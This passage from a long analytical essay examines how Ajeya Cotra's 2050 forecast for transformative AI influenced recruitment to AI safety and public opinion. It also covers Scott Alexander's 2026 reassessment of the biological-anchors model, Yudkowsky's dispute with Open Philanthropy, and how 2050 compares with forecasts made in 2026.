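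Hilton's count excluded people who were still training for the work, as he explained to a reader who was surprised that it was so low. He also excluded himself and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours. About two-thirds of the 300 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy or advocacy.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a more recent guide, puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at around 1,000. "Control" here means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. This figure leaves out policy and advocacy, so the nearest 2022 comparison is Hilton's technical share of about 200 people, which implies fivefold growth rather than threefold. But applying the same two-thirds share to Hilton's upper limit also gives 1,000, so his interval, taken literally, does not quite rule out zero growth. New organisations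 and training programmes make zero growth very unlikely, but the fivefold figure is still imprecise.

If the field did gain 800 researchers, and 1.5% of them would name Cold Takes among their top four influences, the same share as in the 2023 survey, that would be 12 people. This estimate is crude because the survey included many people who were not technical researchers and recorded influences from before most of the growth. It suggests that the evidence supports only a small direct influence, but it leaves out everyone who learned of the forecast in some other way.

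A dozen people is not negligible in a field this small, since one of them might found an organisation or train many others. But some of those who named the blog would have found the field without it. Rose's survey included a question to allow for this, about whether another event would have had a similar effect, but few people can answer that about their own lives with much confidence.

Extra interest also might not produce extra researchers if training places are limited. Hilton thought a shortage of experienced mentors had held the field back. If a training programme has 30 places and an essay inspires another 100 people to apply, the essay changes who gets in and perhaps how good they are, but the programme still produces 30 new researchers. Growth then depends more on money and supervisors to add places than on persuasive writing.

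Recruitment and public perception both changed after 2022, but so did much else. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, about 15 months after Karnofsky began his posts on forecasting transformative AI, and millions of people could try a capable language model. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Funding for recruitment also grew. The foundation's recruitment and training team gave more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. That is about three times what Hilton thought everyone together had spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020.

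The foundation's team thought that many more people entered the field through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. Cotra's report and Karnofsky's series circulated mostly through effective altruism. If they recruited many people, the effect should be easiest to find between 2021 and the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. No count of the field at the start and end of that period is precise enough to show it.

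Open Philanthropy's funding makes attribution even harder. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named at least one programme that the team was funding. If Cotra's forecast made the foundation more willing to fund such programmes, the forecast could have led to the recruitment of people who had never heard of it. This may be its most important effect, but a survey of recruits can't detect it. Establishing it would require the foundation's records of which grants it would have refused without the forecast. Any extra funding may also have been small, since the foundation was already giving AI risk priority before 2020 and Cotra expected her 2022 revision to change little in its spending.

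80,000 Hours also had a reason to recruit people to work on AI risk without Cotra's forecast. In 2016, four years before her draft, it decided that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. Many of the people it advised before 2020 to work on AI risk now lead teams in the field. Its later materials could cite her numbers, which were more definite than what it had before.

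### The wider public

Most people have probably never heard of Cotra's report, so its effect on public opinion must have come mostly through other people's accounts of it. Studies of how people respond to messages about AI risk in general are therefore more useful here than surveys about the report would be.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. People were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

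Because participants were randomly assigned headlines, this is far better evidence of cause and effect than people's recollections of why they changed careers. It suggests that a short message about extreme risk can raise concern. It also weakens a common objection to outreach like Karnofsky's, that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention from problems people already have. However, Hoes and Gilardi compared kinds of outcome, not dates, so we can't tell from their results whether "by 2050" makes a warning stronger or weaker. Reporting concern in a survey is also very different from voting, donating or changing jobs.

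Lifland found it interesting that the American public expected advanced AI so soon yet did so little about it. If he was right, many Americans did not need a forecast to believe that AI might come this century, but they lacked a reason to let it affect their plans. A median of 2050 might even have led some of them to expect it later than they had before.

In the surveys discussed earlier, AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2060, so Cotra's 2050 would have seemed somewhat early to them, though not outlandish. The forecast could therefore have drawn their attention while reassuring another audience.

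By the mid-2020s, 2050 also looked late compared with other forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five. Readers who saw this newer forecast alongside Cotra's original date of 2050 would have been unlikely to find her date alarming.

### Whether 2050 sounded credible or far away

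There are two plausible accounts of how a 2050 median affected people who heard it. The first is that it made the issue respectable. Cautious people who would have dismissed a claim that AI would transform the world in ten years could take seriously a long calculation that put the change around mid-century. Cotra thought forecasts were useful to outsiders for this reason, and Lifland's gradual move toward Open Philanthropy's views is compatible with this account.

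On the other account, the 2050 date made the danger seem distant. A student could finish a degree and spend a decade on something else, and a government could leave the problem to its successors. Yudkowsky worried about this in 2021 and later accused Open Philanthropy of doing harm by promoting the date. Surveys of people who joined the field would miss those who reacted this way, so we can't infer anything from the lack of complaints from them.

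Both effects could occur together, even in the same person. A rough way to think about it is

share who act = share who take the claim seriously × share of those who see a reason to act now

A forecast that more people believe can still lead fewer people to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of an audience believes a forecast of 2035 and half of those believers act on it, which is 10% of the audience. If 40% believe a forecast of 2050 but only a fifth of them act on it, that is 8%. Slightly different numbers would reverse the result, so evidence that people trusted the later date more would not show that it helped recruitment.

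An experiment could measure both parts. Researchers would first ask each participant when they expected transformative AI, since the same date is early for some people and late for others. They would then assign participants at random to read one of several versions of an otherwise identical article:

- no date at all
- a 50% chance by 2035
- a 50% chance by 2050
- an 18% chance by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100

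Researchers would then ask readers how believable the article was and how soon somebody should act, offer them a place on an introductory course, and record who applied. If the 2050 date makes the issue credible, readers of that version should believe the article more than readers of the 2035 version, especially if they had expected transformative AI very late or never. If the 2050 date makes the danger seem remote, its readers should feel less urgency than those given no date, especially if they had expected transformative AI soon. The version with three dates would test whether including the probability of early arrival prevents complacency.

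If 4% of one group applied for the course and 5% of another, such a study would need about 6,700 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gates and Burns had 28. Measuring beliefs would take fewer participants than measuring applications, which is partly why studies of persuasion so often measure only beliefs.

Existing records might be an easier source of evidence. Organisers of introductory courses could ask applicants what they had read, which dates they remembered from it and when they had previously expected transformative AI. They would need to follow up with people who dropped out as well as those who stayed, and ideally find people who read the same material but never applied. That would address the weakness Rose identified, though people who choose to read Karnofsky's series probably differ from those who don't.

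In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, which gave recruiters who followed her work an earlier date to cite. In principle, someone could test whether this affected recruitment by comparing applications to groups that updated their materials with applications to groups that kept the old date. But the effect would be hard to isolate, because ChatGPT was released within four months and many groups had never based their pitch on her median. Any difference would also have to be large to stand out from the normal rise in applications at the start of an academic year.

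## How the estimate has been cited and judged since 2023

In the nearly three-hour recording of its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours spent less than five minutes on when transformative AI might arrive. In 2025 it published a long article on that question, arguing that AGI could come by 2030, perhaps by 2028. Its message to newcomers had changed from "probably this century" to "possibly within five years", and so had the evidence behind it.

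### What replaced the comparison with brains

The 2025 article opened with forecasts from the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful systems in two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had moved from "as soon as 10 years" to three to five. 80,000 Hours thought their forecasts were probably overoptimistic but said there was enough evidence to take them very seriously. Most of that evidence came from tests. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023, and a little over a year later OpenAI's o1 answered about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant fields. In software, AI systems had gone from doing tasks that take an expert a few seconds in 2020 to tasks that take an expert almost an hour in 2024. If that trend continued, by 2028 they would be doing tasks that take an expert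 several weeks.

The 80,000 Hours article kept Cotra's way of adding up computation. It multiplied the growth in training computation, more than fourfold a year, by a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and got about twelvefold yearly growth in "effective" computation. Where Cotra had compared such a total with a requirement taken from biology, 80,000 Hours compared it with recent progress. It projected that by about 2028 somebody would have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective computation of GPT-4, which is roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Anyone who had used those models could picture a step that size without having to judge biological comparisons, such as those with nematodes.

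The newer method doesn't define an endpoint, though, so someone still has to judge how good AI must be. It also extends only a few years ahead. 80,000 Hours argued that spending and the number of researchers could not keep growing at that pace much beyond 2030, so either AGI arrives by around then or progress probably slows a great deal. If 2030 passed without AGI, a reader who knew only this argument would have little basis for a view about 2060 or 2100, whereas Cotra's estimate at least covered those years.

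Wiblin (2026) updated the case in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours episode recorded in July 2026. He first noted that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at an annualised 700% for six months. A naive extrapolation of Anthropic's own growth would bring its revenue level with the output of the whole world in early 2028. He then cited the time horizons that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes for software tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that it completes half the time. Horizons had doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months since.

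Wiblin thought this evidence was less decisive than it looked. METR's human testers are new to each codebase, and somebody who knew it well might finish in a tenth of the time. But if task lengths double every four months, a tenfold exaggeration would set the trend back by only about 13 months. His objection about reliability is stronger. By METR's rule of thumb, when a model succeeds on half its attempts at tasks of a given length, it always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts won't help with the last third, so a company would still need its staff.

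Wiblin's list of works discussed in the episode includes METR, Epoch AI and several recent forecasts, but not Cotra's report. The list mentions her only as the guest on a related episode. Wiblin admitted that earlier in the year he had published an explanation of why people's timelines were getting longer, just as a new generation of coding agents was making them shorter again. A case that leads with the latest revenue and test results needs checking every few months, whereas recruiters could quote "about 2050" for two years before Cotra revised it.

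### Alexander's review

Alexander reassessed the biological anchors in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, four years after his first essay on them. He judged that the parts of the method he had once found strangest had held up. Progress since 2020 had come largely from bigger data centres, as Cotra assumed, and better methods had multiplied the effect of computation instead of making it irrelevant. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared. Alexander still gave Yudkowsky credit for the direction of his objection. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better well before the 2050s, and Alexander thought the first was happening.

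To find out what had gone wrong, Alexander used a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared forecasts with measurements from Epoch AI. Crox was grading Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Davidson had allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they had left out the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual improvement was about 200% a year, or threefold.

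With everything multiplied together, they expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years that is the difference between a factor of 600 and one of 140,000. (Cotra's own trends after 2025 come to only about 2.5-fold a year, so the comparison flatters her slightly.)

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. The OpenAI study she started from found that the compute needed halved every 16 months for image recognition and every 13 months for a standard class of planning problems. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times from 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose slower rates than the OpenAI study found, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured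 speed of progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. The image-recognition task was easy, and most of the obvious improvements had already been made.

Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, not Cotra's, and got AGI in 2030. Alexander concluded that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. But Cotra's model also limited how much algorithms could improve in total, to about a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight. The table below shows roughly what happens to that anchor, which needs 3e34 FLOP with 2020 methods. Each row counts algorithmic gains from 2020 and starts from the 4e26 FLOP that Cotra expected a developer to be able to afford in 2025.

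| Yearly gain from algorithms | Ceiling on the total gain | Yearly growth in affordable FLOP | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1,000-fold | 1.9-fold | 2044 |
| 3-fold | 1,000-fold | 1.9-fold | 2043 |
| 3-fold | none | 1.9-fold | 2032 |
| 3-fold | none | 3.6-fold | 2030 |

(The 1.9-fold growth slows in the early 2040s, when spending reaches 1% of the economy. Counting algorithmic gains only from 2025 moves the first row to 2046.)

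If the ceiling on algorithmic gains stays, correcting the growth rate moves the date by about a year, because a threefold improvement each year would use up the thousandfold gain by 2026. Nearly all of the shift that Alexander described comes from also removing the ceiling. He is right that the forecast's main fault was assuming slow algorithmic progress, but that assumption depended on both the growth rate and the ceiling, and measurements so far contradict only the growth rate. Six years of threefold improvement give a 729-fold gain, so the trend since 2020 has only just reached the point at which Cotra thought it would run out. The row that ends in 2032 requires a gain of about 700,000-fold.

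Some ceiling on algorithmic progress seems necessary. Without one, even the evolution anchor comes within reach around 2041, but this assumes a ten-billion-fold improvement in algorithms that hardly anyone would defend. The mistake was on the cautious side, at least for the claim about this century, because a higher rate of progress or a higher ceiling would bring more of the anchors within reach before 2100 and raise the model's 78%.

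### Horizons, and what earlier critics had noticed

Alexander also used METR's results to test the anchors themselves. AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and they hadn't transformed the world, so he ruled out the anchor based on seconds. He thought requirements of years looked unlikely too, because people can usually divide long projects into shorter pieces. But this confuses how long a job takes a person, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model must act *in training* before it gets useful feedback. Nobody has tested her short-horizon anchor yet, because it needs 1e31 FLOP with 2020 methods. Multiplying the 4e26 FLOP of her 2025 projection by five years of threefold gains gives only about 1e29. If anything, short horizons look more plausible now that models trained mainly to predict the next word can do jobs of several hours.

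It makes little difference to his conclusion. As he pointed out, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and using the medium-horizon anchor alone would give almost the same date.

Two critics had come close to identifying the model's real weakness by 2022. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended almost entirely on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, and noted in an aside that its forecast for algorithms came from a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thought the main complaint was mistaken but that the aside turned out to be "where all the action was". Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed growth rates instead of ranges. The distribution Cotra presented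 to the public was wide, but most of the width came from the anchors, and an error in a growth rate affects the forecast more. Her distribution gave a chance of less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

A few weeks later, in *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a further problem from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, and asked whether everyone had missed it, though he retracted nothing. Cotra's estimate of how far machines lag behind brains relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so making the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would have given nearly the same gap. Yet the model treats it as the gap in 2020 and assumes that better algorithms narrow it from then on.

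Using Cotra's rates, moving the starting year by a decade changes the date for the medium-horizon anchor by three to five years. If algorithms improve threefold a year without limit, the date changes by about six years, so the starting year matters more when progress is faster. The comparisons with organs and leaves are no reason to prefer 2020. The objection applies to only part of the estimate, because Cotra took the amount of training data from published results on the networks of the time.

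### Whether the answer came first

In the comments under the review, one reader explained the error differently, suggesting that social pressure may have more or less fixed the date at around 2050 in advance. If Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, the reader argued, some other input would have shifted until the result sounded reasonable again. The reader meant the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deliberate deceit. As evidence, the reader pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith had both later revised their figures in the direction that opinion around them was moving, and that Cotra had attributed her revision mainly to thinking and conversation.

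Alexander replied that he had taken this possibility seriously and had come to believe it less. As far as he could tell, the study Cotra used was the only real measurement of algorithmic progress available, so she had little choice. She admitted to rounding the rate down, but he thought that even rounding it up would have left the forecast far too late. The study's 16-month doubling time works out to 68% a year, still far below 200%. The other inputs had proved more or less correct. He added that anyone can make this accusation about any claim, and nobody can ever completely disprove it.

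The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 post lists several changes that brought her date forward without simply raising the rate for algorithms, so there must have been room to move the date. The ceilings also support this, since no study required her to stop at a thousandfold, and a looser ceiling would have made the forecast much more sensitive to the rate she chose. This doesn't show that she adjusted anything to reach 2050, but it does mean that Alexander's defence works for the growth rate and much less well for the model as a whole.

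### Yudkowsky's complaint

Two months before Alexander's review, Yudkowsky (2025) made a harsher charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In his view, Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had held badly mistaken beliefs about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and had "explicitly publicly promoted" them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main example on timing was Cotra's median of 30 years. He wrote the post because people kept asking him privately what he thought of the movement's record, and he felt he should give the other side a chance to answer before he said more.

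Yudkowsky invited people to show that the foundation had put its reputation behind earlier dates before ChatGPT. He ruled out forum posts by mid-level staff, which probably excludes the best counterexample, since Cotra had announced her new median of 2040 on a forum in August 2022. He also rejected statements that AGI had a 10% chance by 2036. He compared these to an expert in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, who stands up just as a few passengers begin moving to the lifeboats and declares a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week.

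Several people who knew Open Philanthropy disputed the word "promoted". In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher whose group it had funded agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarized what the foundation believed around 2020. But the researcher remembered no effort to spread that belief, and thought the reports were meant to move the discussion forward. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had seen them as earnest attempts to work something out in public. Yudkowsky accepted that the attempts were earnest but said that earnest people can still be wrong in self-serving ways.

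The defenders have the stronger case about the draft itself, since Cotra asked readers not to spread her figures widely. "Promoted" better describes Karnofsky's series, which he wrote for a general audience and advertised on podcasts. His median in the series was 2060, later than hers, but he also told readers that transformative AI by 2036 was plausible, and compared with the rest of the public he was sounding an alarm. Another commenter gave a useful measure of how far ahead of general opinion the forecast was. In 2020 Cotra projected that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, while superforecasters asked in 2022 expected $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050.

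Some people did hold the "saner beliefs," mostly in private. Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise he ran at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people drew their probability curves for AGI. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. A LessWrong commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously but would not say so openly. The hosts feared that other groups would hear only that AI was important and rush to build it. These recollections are the best support for the idea that the public got a later date than many insiders believed. They also suggest a reason unrelated to Cotra's report, since the hosts had decided to keep quiet two years before it appeared.

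### What Karnofsky and Kokotajlo said

Karnofsky answered by quoting the probabilities he had published in 2021, with the range he thought reasonable around each. He now thought AGI was more than 50% likely by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so". He conceded that his earlier figures might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change had been, but said he knew of very few people whose public forecasts were as specific and looked better. He said many had been confident of later dates, and some who expected AI sooner had been too confident that it would come early. But he now thought Daniel Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was in an old exchange between them.

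Other people defended Cotra by pointing to her hedges. She noted in the report that some advisers she respected expected AI sooner than she did, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her aggressive median of 2040 beside the conservative one of 2090. That range extends ten years before 2050 and 40 years after it, so it excludes the date of around 2030 that some people now expect for AGI. The hedge looks better in terms of probabilities, because the aggressive version gave a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Hardly anyone who repeated "about 2050" to newcomers mentioned that figure.

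Kokotajlo's experience complicates the charge that the method itself misled people. Kokotajlo, who wrote the LessWrong review that compared the draft's framework to a climate model, recalled once changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he believed and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that the method was empty. He asked why people wouldn't admit that the intuition comes first, if the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already think.

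Both descriptions can be true. Although the spreadsheet couldn't show anyone which beliefs to hold, Kokotajlo could use it to see which beliefs about computation, algorithms and spending would commit him to 2030, and other people could then argue with those beliefs one at a time. A newcomer who heard only the output got neither benefit.

Commenters also argued over whether Yudkowsky had forecast any better. One recalled that in 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which suggests a date around 2028. The commenter thought Cotra's forecast would look better than these if AI that could kill everyone and run the economy unaided arrived after 2037, and gave a 55% chance that it would arrive by then. Yudkowsky replied that it is better to say "I don't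 know" than to say a lot of wrong things, and that he had named a direction only because people insist on one.

Yudkowsky also criticized the title of *AI 2027*, a short-timeline scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 and that one commenter considered the AI safety community's most successful piece of public writing. He thought the title traded credibility in 2027 for attention now. One contributor replied that the scenario was never a confident prediction and that 2027 was a plausible year, perhaps the most likely single one. Kokotajlo said his team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected in time, and that with hindsight he would have preferred *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. Another participant was glad of the title because the alternatives would have drawn less attention. Other people had dropped the distribution around Cotra's median when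 they repeated it, whereas *AI 2027* had a single year in its title from the start.

### 2050 among current forecasts

The blogger titotal objected to Yudkowsky that nobody yet knows whose dates are bad, because AGI hasn't arrived. Matthew Barnett defended 2050 as a median for Cotra's own milestone, economic growth of 20–30% a year. That milestone is very demanding, because most economists, as Cotra had acknowledged, doubt that even 6% is plausible this century. Alexander's verdict that the 2050s are no longer plausible is about AGI, so he and Barnett disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

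Forecasts from 2026 cover a wide range of events. In April, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, meaning AI that can take over the programming at an AI company. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, and called such guesses unstable. On Metaculus, the community median for the first general AI system was October 2032 in July. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, reported in June that its expert panel's median for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

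| Forecast | What arrives | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An automated coder | mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | AGI | about 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Barnett, December 2025 | AI that could raise growth to 20–30% a year | about 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
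| Cotra, 2020 | AI that could raise growth to 20–30% a year | about 2050 |

The order of the milestones mostly reflects how hard each one is to reach. An automated coder is one step towards general AI, and on most accounts growth of 20% would come some time after general AI. The institute's definition of AGI is also strict, since AGI does not count as reached while the best people still outperform the machine in even one occupation.

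The institute's date is easily quoted without its condition. The panel's median chance that AGI will exist by 2100 was 80%. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the unconditional probability for 2050 is only about 40%, somewhat below the 47% from Cotra's model. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers. So in the summer of 2026, a panel of experts still gave figures, for a different milestone, that were not far from those in Cotra's report. The figures from the report that Karnofsky had passed on to the public five years earlier were about even odds by 2055 and four in five by 2100.
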